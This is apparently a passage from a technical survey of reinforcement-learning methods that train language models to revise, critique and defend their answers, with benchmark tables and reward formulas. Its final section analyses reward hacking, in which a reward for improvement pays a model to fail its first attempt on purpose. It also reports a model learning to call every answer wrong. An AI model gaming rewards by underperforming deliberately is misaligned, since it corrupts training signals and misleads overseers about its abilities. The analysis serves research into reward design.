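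Samanta and colleagues give a theoretical reason to choose the reset point carefully. Let p be the probability that a randomly chosen point in the model's reasoning is one where a better next step would substantially improve the result. A perfect guide to such points reduces the number of continuations needed for a reliable update by a factor of 1/p². If p is 0.1, the update needs 100 times fewer continuations, and its guaranteed improvement is five times larger. The proof covers one update of an idealised algorithm with a guide that never errs, so it doesn't establish how much a model would gain from its own guesses.

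In the main experiment, the researchers trained two models on 400 olympiad mathematics problems and tested them on ten benchmarks, with three training runs per method. SRPO had the best score on seven benchmarks with Qwen2.5-14B and on six with OLMo-3-7B. The table shows some of the average scores, in per cent.

| Model and test | Untrained | GRPO | RRPO | SRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, olympiad mathematics | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.7 | 25.5 |
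| Qwen, CommonsenseQA | 65.8 | 66.1 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Qwen, materials science | 30.0 | 29.4 | 37.5 | 39.3 |
| Qwen, physics | 26.6 | 26.9 | 39.8 | 45.5 |
| OLMo, CommonsenseQA | 72.2 | 72.3 | 56.9 | 74.8 |
| OLMo, materials science | 44.6 | 51.3 | 37.9 | 55.9 |
| OLMo, physics | 45.4 | 42.3 | 33.9 | 54.5 |

None of these methods improved Qwen on olympiad problems, the kind used in training. The large gains came in other subjects, where results varied widely between runs. The standard deviation was 11.8 points for SRPO on physics with Qwen and 16.7 points for GRPO on CommonsenseQA. This variation suggests that something besides reasoning, perhaps answer format, affected some of the scores.

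How much it helped to let the model choose the step also differed between Qwen and OLMo. With Qwen, random resets beat GRPO by 12.9 points on physics, compared with 18.6 for SRPO. With OLMo, random resets did worse than GRPO on all three tests in the table, while SRPO did better.

The programming results are more consistent. On 383 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition programming tasks, OLMo reached a given pass rate two to three times faster with SRPO than with GRPO or RRPO, and finished with a higher pass rate. But training and evaluation used the same problems with different tests, so the result shows faster learning on those problems without establishing that it transfers to new ones.

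With resets, SRPO processed only 1.08 times as many tokens as GRPO in the programming run, because each continuation reused the start of a failed solution. Training took about 1.5 times as long, because the program has to wait for a failure and then for the model to choose a step before it can sample the second group.

### When the model names the wrong step

If the model names a step before the error, the program discards correct work that the continuations have to redo. If it names a step after the error, the error stays in the shared text, and every continuation has to work around it or detect it without being prompted.

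Samanta and colleagues compared the trained model's choices of where to reset on the programming task with those of Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model. About half of the resets came at or before the step that Claude identified as the error. When the shared text did not contain the error, at least one of the four continuations succeeded in 28.7 per cent of cases, compared with 16.3 per cent when it did. The problems themselves may explain part of this difference, since errors that are hard to find may also be hard to fix.

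Being right half the time may not be much better than chance. The solutions averaged about 17 steps. If the error were in the seventh, a random reset would come at or before it 41 per cent of the time (7 in 17). In 98 per cent of cases, the model's whole response was a step number. Letting it reason first might improve its accuracy, but would use more tokens.

A late reset mostly wastes computation, because the model learns nothing from a group of four failures. At the start of the programming run, only 3.9 per cent of continuations succeeded, and 87.5 per cent of groups had no difference in results. By the end, 12.5 per cent of continuations succeeded, and 65.6 per cent of groups had no difference. In the meantime, the model can keep learning from the group of ordinary solutions. SRPO did worse on most benchmarks when the researchers replaced that group with more continuations.

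### Credit from later attempts in Kevin

Resets work best when a solution has a clear sequence of steps. A program that runs too slowly may have no single faulty line, and it may be useful mainly as a starting point for a faster one. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ-32B to write CUDA kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. An incorrect kernel scores 0, and a correct one scores 0.3 plus its speedup over the standard PyTorch version, so a kernel that runs twice as fast scores 2.3. The model keeps revising after a correct answer because the kernel may still get faster.

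When the researchers trained on single attempts, the reward levelled off after about 50 steps. Many kernels needed only a small fix to compile but earned nothing, which discouraged the model from writing them. With several attempts, each kernel can earn part of the scores that follow it:

return of attempt t = rₜ + γ × rₜ₊₁ + γ² × rₜ₊₂ + …

Here r is an attempt's own score and γ is the discount factor. The final model was trained with γ = 0.4. Suppose the first kernel fails, the second is correct but runs at half the standard speed, and the third runs at 1.2 times the standard speed.

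| Attempt | Own score | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 1.5 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.4 × 1.5 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.50 |

The failed kernel gets some credit, but much less than the kernels that work. Baronio and colleagues first tried two simpler rules. One gave each attempt only its own score, which would leave the first kernel with 0, however useful it was. The other gave every attempt the best score in the sequence, which would credit all three with 1.5, including any that contributed nothing.

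Discounting gives an attempt credit for later scores whether or not it helped produce them. If the model had discarded its first kernel and started again, that kernel would still have received 0.56. An attempt's position also affects its credit, because the training program compares the returns of all attempts at a task. In a sequence of four kernels that each score 1, the first has a return of 1.62 and the last has a return of 1.

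Baronio and colleagues also tried a discount factor of 0.8 and a rule that uses the highest discounted score instead of the sum. The sum with a factor of 0.4 gave weaker first attempts but improved the most over eight attempts. The highest score with a factor of 0.8 did better with fewer attempts.

They trained on 180 tasks, with 16 sequences of four attempts per task, and tested on 100 others. The table compares the resulting model with a version trained on single attempts. Each model wrote 128 kernels per task, either independently or in 16 sequences of eight. Speed is measured for the best correct kernel on each task relative to PyTorch, then averaged over all tasks, counting unsolved tasks as 0.

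| Training | Tasks solved, independent | Speed, independent | Tasks solved, sequences | Speed, sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 0.42 | 57% | 0.53 |
| Single attempts | 73% | 0.70 | 82% | 0.85 |
| Several attempts | 76% | 0.65 | 82% | 1.10 |

Training on several attempts led to clearly faster kernels when the model could revise its work, but not when it wrote each kernel independently. This is good evidence that the model learned to use earlier kernels and their test results. The gain was uneven and didn't extend to correctness. Both trained models beat PyTorch on 43 per cent of tasks, so the higher average came from faster kernels rather than from beating PyTorch on more tasks. The comparison covers the whole training method, so it doesn't show how much the discount contributed. A later section describes how models exploited this reward.

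### Several revisions of the same failure

Kevin's training follows each kernel with a single revision, which may succeed or fail by luck. *MURPHY* reduces the role of luck by using a tree of revisions. In its main experiments, the model writes eight programs for a task and then eight revisions of each one that fails, so a task can require 8 + 64 = 72 programs.

The tree also makes comparisons fairer. The training algorithm compares the eight revisions of a failed program only with one another, so a revision does not lose credit for starting from a worse program.

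Crediting a failed program with the best score among its revisions can remove the differences between first attempts. Suppose two of the eight first programs pass and each of the other six has at least one successful revision. All eight then get a credit of 1, so the model gets no signal to prefer the programs that worked immediately. Even so, this rule did better in the experiments than using an average. OLMo-2-7B scored 52.2 per cent on HumanEval after up to three attempts when trained with this rule, compared with 41.9 per cent with the average. With Qwen3-1.7B, the difference was only about one point. *MURPHY* attributes the advantage to rare successes, which have little effect on an average.

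The main baseline is a version of GRPO that starts with 72 programs per task, revises each failure once and gives both attempts the same credit. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on LiveCodeBench, in per cent. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the net share of first failures that the model corrected.

| Problems and training | First program | After up to five attempts | Failures corrected |
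|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, none | 45.3 | 61.7 | 30 |
| Medium, GRPO with one revision | 47.9 | 60.6 | 24 |
| Medium, MURPHY | 51.1 | 67.6 | 34 |
| Hard, none | 10.8 | 19.2 | 9 |
| Hard, GRPO with one revision | 11.1 | 19.1 | 9 |
| Hard, MURPHY | 14.3 | 24.3 | 12 |

Judging by these figures, much of the gain in *MURPHY* comes from better first programs, though the paper presents it mainly as better use of feedback. On the medium problems, the trained model led the untrained one by 5.8 points on the first program and by 5.9 points after five attempts. The correction rate also rose, by 4 points on medium problems and 2 on hard ones. The comparison with GRPO changes both the credit rule and the number of revisions per failure, so it does not isolate the effect of passing credit back.

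To reduce the computation the tree requires, the training program can discard groups of revisions whose scores hardly differ. Keeping 40 of the 72 programs cut the time for each training step from 72.7 to 57.2 seconds and lowered accuracy by less than one point. The time saved is limited because the model must write all the programs before any can be scored and discarded. Training with a third round did not clearly help Qwen3-1.7B. Its score was lower on HumanEval (83.9 per cent, compared with 86.6) and almost unchanged on MBPP.

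### Rewarding progress within a chain of thought

A long chain of thought usually has no complete programs or answers to score along the way. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, divided such chains at words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often mark a change of direction. They measured the value of each stretch by stopping the model's reasoning and asking for its best answer:

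progress of a stretch = chance of a right answer after it − chance of a right answer before it

Suppose the chance of a correct final answer starts at 0.2 and is 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 after each of three stretches. Their progress values are +0.3, −0.1 and +0.5, whereas a reward based only on the final answer would give all three the same credit. The training objective multiplies these values by a constant α and adds them to the usual reward for a correct final answer. SCoRe's progress bonus compares the correctness of two finished attempts, but here a stretch can earn credit without containing an answer if it makes a correct one more likely.

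Qu and colleagues designed the method, called Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (MRT), after finding that longer reasoning does not always help. They tested a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on difficult mathematics problems. In chains with more than 40 stretches, accuracy did not rise steadily and sometimes fell as the model continued. Accuracy was often higher when they stopped the model earlier, sampled several answers and took the most common one.

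The method has two versions. The first fine-tunes the model on its own successful reasoning. The model gives 20 answers from each stopping point, and the training program keeps the chains that make the most progress and lead to a right answer. The second uses reinforcement learning and measures progress indirectly. It stops a chain at a random point, has some samples answer immediately and lets the rest continue reasoning. If one of four immediate answers is right and three of four continued ones are, the average reward is 0.5. Continuing then has an average advantage of +0.25 and stopping has −0.25, before division by the standard deviation. If both succeed equally often, the reward doesn't favor further reasoning.

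The table shows the average accuracy of two models with 1.5 billion parameters on five mathematics benchmarks, in per cent.

| Starting model | Before training | GRPO | MRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 54.5 | 55.0 | 55.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.9 | 46.0 | 47.1 |

The headline claim of a two- to threefold gain compares improvements over the starting model. MRT improved DeepScaleR by 1.4 points and GRPO improved it by 0.5, while the other model improved by 2.2 and 1.1 points respectively. MRT therefore beat GRPO by only about one point. Its more substantial advantage is in token use, which was about 1.5 times as efficient as GRPO's. MRT achieved this without losing accuracy, whereas a direct penalty on length reduced DeepScaleR's average to 50.8 per cent.

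### What each method has to estimate

| Method | Part that receives credit | What training has to estimate | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRPO | Text after the reset | Where the first error is, and which continuations do best | About 1.5 times GRPO's training time |
| Kevin | Each attempt | Nothing beyond the scores, since the discount is fixed | Sequences of attempts that must run one after another |
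| MURPHY | Each attempt | The value of a failure, from up to eight revisions | Up to 72 programs per task for two rounds |
| MRT | Each stretch of reasoning | The chance of a right answer at a stopping point | 20 answers per point in the fine-tuning version |

Assigning credit more finely requires more precise estimates, because a single stretch of reasoning usually changes the chance of success less than a whole attempt does. If the true chance is near 0.5, an estimate from 20 answers has a standard error of about 0.11, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 0.16. A real improvement of 0.1 would often be hard to distinguish from noise. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.05 would take about 200 answers at each point. Reinforcement learning can tolerate noisy estimates because the errors partly cancel over many problems, but they have more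 effect on the choice of the best stopping point in one chain.

Resets need less compute because they examine only one point per problem, but they depend on the model finding its own error. A fixed discount needs the least compute and makes sense when each attempt builds on the previous one, as it often does in kernel writing. If the model tends to start afresh, the discount rewards failures that contributed nothing. Sampling several revisions doesn't fully solve this, because eight revisions can all succeed on an easy task, whatever the failed program contained. Measuring what the failure contributed would also require sampling new programs written without it and comparing their success rate with that of the revisions.

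## Teaching a model to judge an answer before changing it

A model that revises its own work has to decide whether its answer is wrong and, if so, what to replace it with. Rewarding only the final answer trains its judgement of whether an answer is wrong indirectly. For example, the model earns no reward if it correctly detects an error but replaces it with a different one, and it earns the full reward if it wrongly doubts a right answer but reaches the same answer again after reworking the problem.

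In *Self-rewarding correction for mathematical reasoning*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had not been trained to correct itself, two attempts at each of the 500 competition problems in MATH500. It solved 65.4 per cent on the first attempt. When prompted to revise without being told whether its answer was right, it changed 15.4 per cent of all answers from right to wrong and 1.4 per cent from wrong to right. When the researchers used the reference answers to select only wrong answers for revision, the model no longer spoiled correct ones, but it still corrected only 1.4 per cent of all answers, or about 4 per cent of its mistakes.

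If a model revises only the answers it judges wrong, then

net gain = (wrong answers × share detected × share of those corrected) − (right answers × share doubted × share of those spoiled)

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 problems right. It detects half of its 40 mistakes and corrects a quarter of those, which gains 5 answers. It also flags a tenth of its right answers as wrong and spoils half of those, which loses 3. Detecting every mistake would raise the number of corrected answers from 5 to 10, as would correcting half of the mistakes it already detects.

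### Rewarding only the final answer

Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to write a verdict after each answer and to revise only if the verdict was "wrong". They began with supervised fine-tuning. To build the training data, they had the model answer, judge and revise under separate prompts, then used the reference answers to select about 32,000 sequences. In some, the model accepted a right answer, or rejected a wrong one and corrected it. In others, it rejected a right answer and then reached it again. For these, they trained the model only on the recovery, not on the false verdict.

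Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for a correct final answer but not for its verdict. Arrows in the table run from accuracy on the first attempt to accuracy on the final answer, both in per cent.

| Test | Supervised stage only | Supervised stage, then PPO | PPO on single attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 72.6 → 77.2 | 75.8 → 80.2 | 79.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 35.4 → 39.4 | 41.0 → 43.4 | 39.5 |
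| Minerva Math | 23.2 → 28.7 | 34.0 → 38.4 | 33.1 |

The final answers were more accurate than those from ordinary single-attempt training on all three tests, though on MATH500 the difference was only four problems. Reinforcement learning mainly improved the first attempts. The gap between attempts held steady or grew until about step 100, then narrowed.

Training made the model more likely to approve its own answers, but did not consistently improve its verdicts. On OlympiadBench, the share of right answers that it judged correct rose from 89.6 to 97.8 per cent, while the share of wrong answers that it judged wrong fell from 45.9 to 39.3 per cent. On MATH500, it correctly approved more right answers after training but still identified only about 48 per cent of wrong ones.

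The reward encourages the model to approve its earlier answers. If the model can correct only a tenth of the mistakes it detects, detecting one raises its expected reward by 0.1, whereas approving a right answer always preserves a reward of 1. Xiong and colleagues likewise suggest that the model leans towards approval because correcting an answer is harder than keeping one.

### Rewarding the verdict as well

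*S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared this indirect training with a direct reward for each verdict. Its models alternate between solving and checking within one response until a check approves the answer. Each model first went through supervised fine-tuning on 3,100 to 4,600 examples. Each example contained up to four attempts, with the failed ones taken from the model's own output. The model was trained on every verdict but only on the final, correct solution, so it did not learn to reproduce the mistakes.

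Ma and colleagues used examples in which the answer is checked without solving the problem again. Existing models tend to check by re-solving the problem, which biases them towards approving the answer. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, re-solving recognised 91.2 per cent of right first answers but only 56.7 per cent of wrong ones. Checking without re-solving was less accurate overall but more balanced, recognising 82.8 per cent of right answers and 68.0 per cent of wrong ones.

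They then tried two rewards. The outcome reward gives the whole response +1 if its last answer is right and −1 otherwise. The process reward gives +1 or −1 to every answer and every verdict. It compares each answer or verdict with others that have the same record of earlier successes and failures, so a verdict on a wrong answer is compared with other verdicts on wrong answers. The table shows average percentage accuracy on seven mathematics tests.

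| Model | Untrained | Supervised stage | Outcome reward | Process reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.6 | 36.7 | 40.3 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 35.3 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 44.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.6 | 59.3 | 62.4 | 62.0 |

The supervised stage alone produced the paper's headline result, raising Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 51.0 to 81.6 per cent on MATH500. Reinforcement learning added 2 to 3 points. The supervised gain may have little to do with self-correction, since fine-tuning on the same number of long reasoning examples from a stronger model gave 80.2 per cent.

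On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the process reward improved verdict accuracy more than the outcome reward did, but it did not lead to better final answers. Verdict accuracy can rise without much benefit if the model mostly gets better at approving answers that were already right. The outcome reward consistently made the model better at detecting wrong answers, which affects the final answer more directly.

*PAG* skips the supervised stage. A correct attempt earns a reward of 1, as does an accurate verdict, and attempts can also earn a progress bonus like the one in SCoRe. Training changed the verdicts on MATH500 a great deal (figures in per cent):

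| Model | Right answers recognised | Wrong answers recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untrained | 52.9 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, after PAG | 91.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 57.8 | 14.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after PAG | 94.2 | 76.4 |

The two rates for an untrained model add up to well under 100 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Many of its responses probably contained no usable verdict, so some of the improvement may come from better formatting. The trained models' verdicts are still informative. When the models wrote several answers to a problem and picked the one they judged most likely to be right, they scored 1 to 1.5 points higher than when they took the most common answer.

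Better verdicts led to only modest gains in accuracy. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 62.2 per cent on the first attempt to 65.2 per cent on the final answer. Its recognition rates imply that it detected mistakes on about 25 per cent of all problems and judged right answers to be wrong on another 5.5 per cent. It failed to correct most of the mistakes it detected. The net gain of 3 points means that it corrected 12 per cent of them if revision spoiled none of those right answers, and 34 per cent if revision spoiled them all.

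*PAG* reports better final answers with its method than with its own version of SCoRe, but not always a larger gain from revision. Averaged over four tests, Qwen2.5-7B improved between attempts from 36.3 to 38.3 per cent with PAG and from 34.8 to 37.4 per cent with SCoRe. Llama 3 8B gained 1.6 points with PAG and 3.2 with SCoRe. Only the smallest model gained more with PAG.

PAG depends on keeping the rewards for verdicts and revisions separate, so it uses a discount factor of 0 between turns. When the reward for a revision also counted toward the verdict before it, the model learned to call every answer wrong. Under that scheme, calling a right answer right earns 1 and ends the exchange. Calling it wrong earns 0 but allows another attempt, and repeating the right answer then earns 1, so the model loses almost no reward by misjudging it. Calling a wrong answer wrong earns 1 plus the chance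 of a reward for correcting it.

### Scoring a critique by the corrections that follow

A verdict can be accurate without helping the model fix anything. Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, reward critiques for their usefulness. The model solves a problem, writes a critique of its solution and then writes several corrections based on that critique. The critique earns

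(right corrections ÷ corrections sampled) − 1 if it contains invented claims

The first solution gets a reward of 1 if it is right. The critique's reward is the fraction of corrections that are right, so if six of eight are right it gets 0.75, or −0.25 if hand-written rules detect invented content. A correction gets 1 plus a bonus if it is right.

The share of corrections that are right estimates the chance of success after the critique, much as *MURPHY* estimates the value of a failed program. The two estimates are equally uninformative on easy problems. The penalty for inventions addresses a related problem, in which a false critique is followed by a right answer.

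Bao and colleagues also started with supervised fine-tuning, using critiques that a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote with access to the reference solutions. They found that these examples become outdated, as Kumar and colleagues had found for corrections. After three rounds of fine-tuning on critiques, the Qwen model scored 32.5 per cent when it critiqued the previous round's solutions but 24.8 per cent when it critiqued its own solutions.

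The method averaged 78.4 per cent across four mathematics tests with Qwen2.5-7B and 68.8 per cent with DeepSeek-Math-7B. These scores were 3.7 and 5.4 points higher than those of the best competing method, which fine-tunes on critiques over several rounds. The main comparison doesn't separate first solutions from corrections, so the gain could come from either.

### Training against its own objections

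In all these methods, the only challenge to an answer comes from the model's own check. Models often also face objections from users and other programs, and these may be right or wrong. In a recent Microsoft Research preprint, Abbasloo and Cheng train models to handle such objections with a method called Self-Disagreement.

The model answers a question and then, in a separate context, argues against its answer. It is told to dispute the strategy and reasoning even where they look correct, and it does not see the reference answer. The model then returns to the original exchange, judges whether the opposing answer is correct and gives a final answer. Because it objects to right answers as readily as wrong ones, it has to learn when to keep its original answer.

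The method penalises two kinds of mistake. Capitulation is giving up a right first answer and ending with a wrong one. Stubbornness is ending with a wrong answer when the first answer was wrong and the challenge was right. The reward for an exchange is

β × (final answer right) + 0.4 × (verdict right) + 1 × (first answer right) − 0.5 × (capitulation) − 0.5 × (stubbornness)

where each bracket is 1 or 0. The multiplier β is 2 if both the first answer and the opposing answer are wrong, and 1 otherwise. If the program cannot read the first answer or the verdict, the whole reward becomes −0.75. The table shows the totals when the verdict and the final answer are both right or both wrong.

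| First answer | Opposing answer | Both right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Right | 1.4 | −0.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2.4 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 2.4 | 0.5 |

The model earns 1.9 more reward for keeping a right answer against a wrong challenge than for giving it up, and 1.9 more for accepting a right challenge than for refusing it. The third row shows the reward for finding an answer that neither side had proposed. This reward could also encourage a model to get its first answer wrong, and a later section covers the checks for this.

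GRPO applies the total reward to the first and final answers together, in groups of eight exchanges per question. The opposing argument gets no credit, so training does not teach the model to raise weak objections. The researchers started with 2,629 questions in mathematics, science, code and common-sense reasoning. They trained on the 476 that the untrained model solved between 5 and 60 per cent of the time.

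### Results under challenge

Abbasloo and Cheng measured behaviour under challenge using 17 challengers and 327 questions held out of training. Fifteen challengers were other models, from small open ones to frontier systems, and the other two were the model being tested and its untrained version. Each model answered every question once, and each challenger argued against that answer.

The table gives two rates as percentages. "Holds" is how often the model ended with the right answer when it had been right and the challenger wrong. "Yields" is how often it ended with the right answer when it had been wrong and the challenger right. The last column covers all cases, including those where both sides were right or both were wrong.

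| Model and training | Holds | Yields | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 53.3 | 84.1 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, single attempts | 50.0 | 83.6 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, SCoRe | 49.1 | 86.1 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, Self-Disagreement | 88.9 | 53.3 | 75.8 |
| Gemma-2 9B, untrained | 25.1 | 93.2 | 52.1 |
| Gemma-2 9B, single attempts | 21.1 | 92.8 | 51.0 |
| Gemma-2 9B, SCoRe | 28.9 | 90.2 | 54.0 |
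| Gemma-2 9B, Self-Disagreement | 89.5 | 55.4 | 67.4 |

The untrained models gave in to most challenges, whether their answers were right or wrong. Single-attempt training raised Qwen's accuracy on first answers from 67.6 to 71.4 per cent, but the share of right answers it gave up when challenged also rose, from 31.8 to 38.9 per cent.

SCoRe's results also stayed close to those of the untrained models. Its training never includes a worked argument for another answer, so the result shows that its kind of self-correction did not carry over to disputes. It is only weak evidence of how well SCoRe works in its own setting. Self-Disagreement also had the advantage of being trained with the test prompt. Abbasloo and Cheng tried a simpler prompt that did not ask for a verdict, and the other Qwen models did worse with it.

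Each model had to respond to its own objections on nine public benchmarks. The results show, in per cent, how much this added compared with the model's first answers.

| Training | Qwen: first answer | Qwen: final answer | Gemma: first answer | Gemma: final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 50.0 | 27.0 | 19.9 |
| Single attempts | 54.1 | 50.1 | 37.0 | 23.1 |
| SCoRe | 55.3 | 53.2 | 32.9 | 31.5 |
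| Self-Disagreement | 55.6 | 55.9 | 36.9 | 37.8 |

Self-Disagreement improved Qwen's final accuracy by 5.9 points, but the trained model's final answers were only 0.3 points better than its first ones. For Gemma, the difference was 0.9 points. The training improved the models' first answers and stopped their objections from lowering accuracy, but arguing with themselves still did little to help them find better answers.

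SCoRe did much better here than on the 327 questions, and its gain was more than half of Self-Disagreement's for both models. Part of this gain came from better first answers, and each model also faced different objections because it wrote its own. When Abbasloo and Cheng gave every model the same first answers and arguments from an outside challenger, SCoRe's final accuracy was within 1.5 points of the untrained model's in all four comparisons, while Self-Disagreement gained between 6 and 14 points.

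### Better judgement or more resistance

Self-Disagreement made the models less willing to accept correct challenges. The yield rate fell by 31 points for Qwen and 38 for Gemma. A model can raise its score just by resisting more challenges if its first answer is right more often than the challenger's, as Qwen's usually was on these questions.

Qwen's overall improvement depends heavily on the mix of cases. Cases in which it should hold made up 41.2 per cent of the total, and its improvement on them added 14.7 points to final accuracy. Cases in which it should yield made up 13.0 per cent, and its decline on them subtracted 4.0 points. If the two kinds of case had been equally common, the same changes in the two rates would have added only about 1.3 points. The equivalent figure for Gemma is about 8 points, so its improvement depends much less on the mix.

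To compare the models more fairly, Abbasloo and Cheng gave every model the untrained model's first answers and the same 17 sets of arguments. They then averaged the hold and yield rates, so that a model could not score higher merely by trading one for the other. Self-Disagreement raised this average from 68.7 to 73.8 per cent for Qwen and from 59.0 to 76.2 per cent for Gemma. SCoRe reached 68.9 per cent for Qwen and 62.5 per cent for Gemma.

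They also tried to produce the same resistance without training. Instructing Qwen to keep its first answer unless the challenger proved it wrong beyond doubt raised the average only to 70.3 per cent. In another test, on the public benchmarks, they raised the probability of the first answer until the untrained models changed their answers as rarely as the trained ones. Self-Disagreement's average was still 7 to 18 points higher. The trained models had therefore become better at telling right challenges from wrong ones, but this improvement explains only part of Qwen's main reported gain.

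Persuasion-balanced training, an earlier method, teaches models to accept persuasion towards right answers and resist it towards wrong ones. In Abbasloo and Cheng's test of its released Llama model, the hold rate rose by 15.1 points and the yield rate fell by 14.7, so the average was almost unchanged. Self-Disagreement raised the average for the same starting model by 5.9 points, but the two methods used different training data.

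Resisting a challenge lowers accuracy when the challenger is much stronger than the model. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, the untrained Gemma model ended with 76.3 per cent of answers right and the trained one with 72.3. The trained model would have done about 2 points better by always adopting the challenger's answer. Training helped against most other challengers, and the final accuracy of both models depended much less on which of these challengers they faced.

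Training did little to help when both sides were wrong. Qwen found the right answer in 4.3 per cent of these cases, up from 3.5, and Gemma in 3.8 per cent, down from 10.1. The reward for a right final answer is doubled in these cases, but the models mostly learned to choose between two proposed answers.

### Which parts of the training mattered

Abbasloo and Cheng trained other versions of Qwen with parts of the method removed. The table shows how these versions responded to their own objections on the 327 questions. Capitulations are given as a percentage of all questions.

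| Training | Capitulations | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3 | 62.8 |
| Second look at the answer, no objection | 15.0 | 60.7 |
| Objection, but only the first answer rewarded | 14.0 | 61.8 |
| Verdict required but not rewarded | 2.9 | 70.5 |
| Complete method | 1.0 | 73.5 |

Most of the improvement appeared once the model had to judge an objection and was then rewarded for its final answer. Rewarding the verdict itself made less difference. In the test with identical exchanges, the verdict reward raised the hold rate by 6.2 points and lowered the yield rate by 7.6, with no clear change in their average. Like the results from Ma and colleagues, this suggests that a final-answer reward can train judgement about as well as a separate reward for verdicts, provided that training makes the final answer depend on the judgement.

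The penalties set the balance between holding and yielding. When the researchers raised the stubbornness penalty from 0.5 to 2, the model held 5.3 points less often and yielded 6.5 points more often, again with no clear change in the average. Someone who expects mostly reliable challengers could therefore raise this penalty to train a more receptive model.

The content of the objections also mattered. In one version, the response to every answer was the same vague passage, which criticised the reasoning without naming an error or proposing another answer. This gave a gain of 2.7 points on the nine benchmarks, compared with 5.9 for the complete method. Part of the difference may come from the reward, because a passage that proposes no answer can never be right, so the model never has to give in. Objections from a larger model, Qwen3-14B, gave a gain of 5.1 points, no better than the model's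 own objections.

The same training also raised the final accuracy of four other models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, by 2 to 15 points. The trained Qwen and Gemma models kept their lead through three rounds of objections. All of this evidence comes from questions whose answers a program can check, and the reward needs a reference answer for each question. A later section covers training without reference answers.

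## When a reward for improvement pays for failing first

A model can get more reward for improvement by becoming better at correcting its mistakes or by making more mistakes that it can correct. The second is deliberate first failure, in which training makes the first answer worse because a later improvement gets more reward. Despite the name, the model doesn't have to plan this, because training only has to reinforce exchanges in which a wrong answer happened to come before a right one.

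### The size of the incentive

In its second stage, SCoRe pays r₁ for the first attempt and r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁) for the revision. Together these come to

total = (1 − α) × r₁ + (1 + α) × r₂

When α is above 1, a correct first answer lowers the total reward. The table shows the totals for α = 2 and for α = 10, the value used in SCoRe. Kumar and colleagues publish the formula but not these totals. The totals and the thresholds below follow from the formula by simple arithmetic.

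| Change | α = 2 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 3 | 11 |
| Right, then right | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right, then wrong | −1 | −9 |

Suppose a model is sure of its first answer. Let a be the chance that its revision is right if it gives that answer, and b the chance if it gives a wrong one instead. The right first answer earns (1 − α) + (1 + α)a on average, and the wrong one earns (1 + α)b. Failing first therefore pays if

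a − b < (α − 1) ÷ (α + 1)

The left side of the inequality is how much a right first answer helps the revision. At α = 2, failing first earns more reward if that help is less than one third. With a = 0.95 and b = 0.75, a right first answer earns 1.85 and a wrong one earns 2.25. At α = 10, the threshold is 9/11, or about 0.82, so failing first would earn more even if the model recovered only 20 per cent of the time. At α = 1 or below, failing first earns more only if a right first answer makes the revision worse.

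Ordinary mistakes are enough to start the process. Suppose GRPO samples eight exchanges for one problem at α = 2 and credits the total reward to both attempts. Four exchanges are right on both attempts, three are wrong and then right, and one is wrong on both. The average total is 2.125. Before division by the standard deviation, the four right first answers each get an advantage of −0.125, the three wrong ones that were later corrected each get +0.875, and the wrong one that was not corrected gets −2.125. The wrong first answers average +0.125, so the update makes them more likely.

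The incentive to fail first is strongest on easy problems, where the model can give the right answer after a wrong one. Failing on purpose doesn't increase its reward on a problem it would have got wrong anyway.

### Which tokens receive the revision's reward

The total reward across both attempts creates an incentive to fail first, but this affects the first attempt only if training credits that attempt's tokens with the revision's reward. SCoRe's training doesn't do this, because Kumar and colleagues used a discount factor of 0 in all their main experiments.

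With a discount factor γ, the first attempt's credit is

(1 − γα) × r₁ + γ(1 + α) × r₂

Failing first can then earn the model more reward if γ × α is above 1. At α = 10, any discount factor above 0.1 meets this condition. In their one reported test with a positive discount factor, Kumar and colleagues set it to 0.8 and α to 1, so failing first would not have increased the reward. The test therefore doesn't show what would happen if a large bonus were combined with credit passed back to the first attempt.

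The accuracy figures are consistent with this account. SCoRe's first attempts on MATH were right 60.0 per cent of the time with or without the bonus. The comparison used 500 problems, with no repeated runs reported, so a loss of a point or two could go undetected, but a model that had learned to fail first would probably have lost much more.

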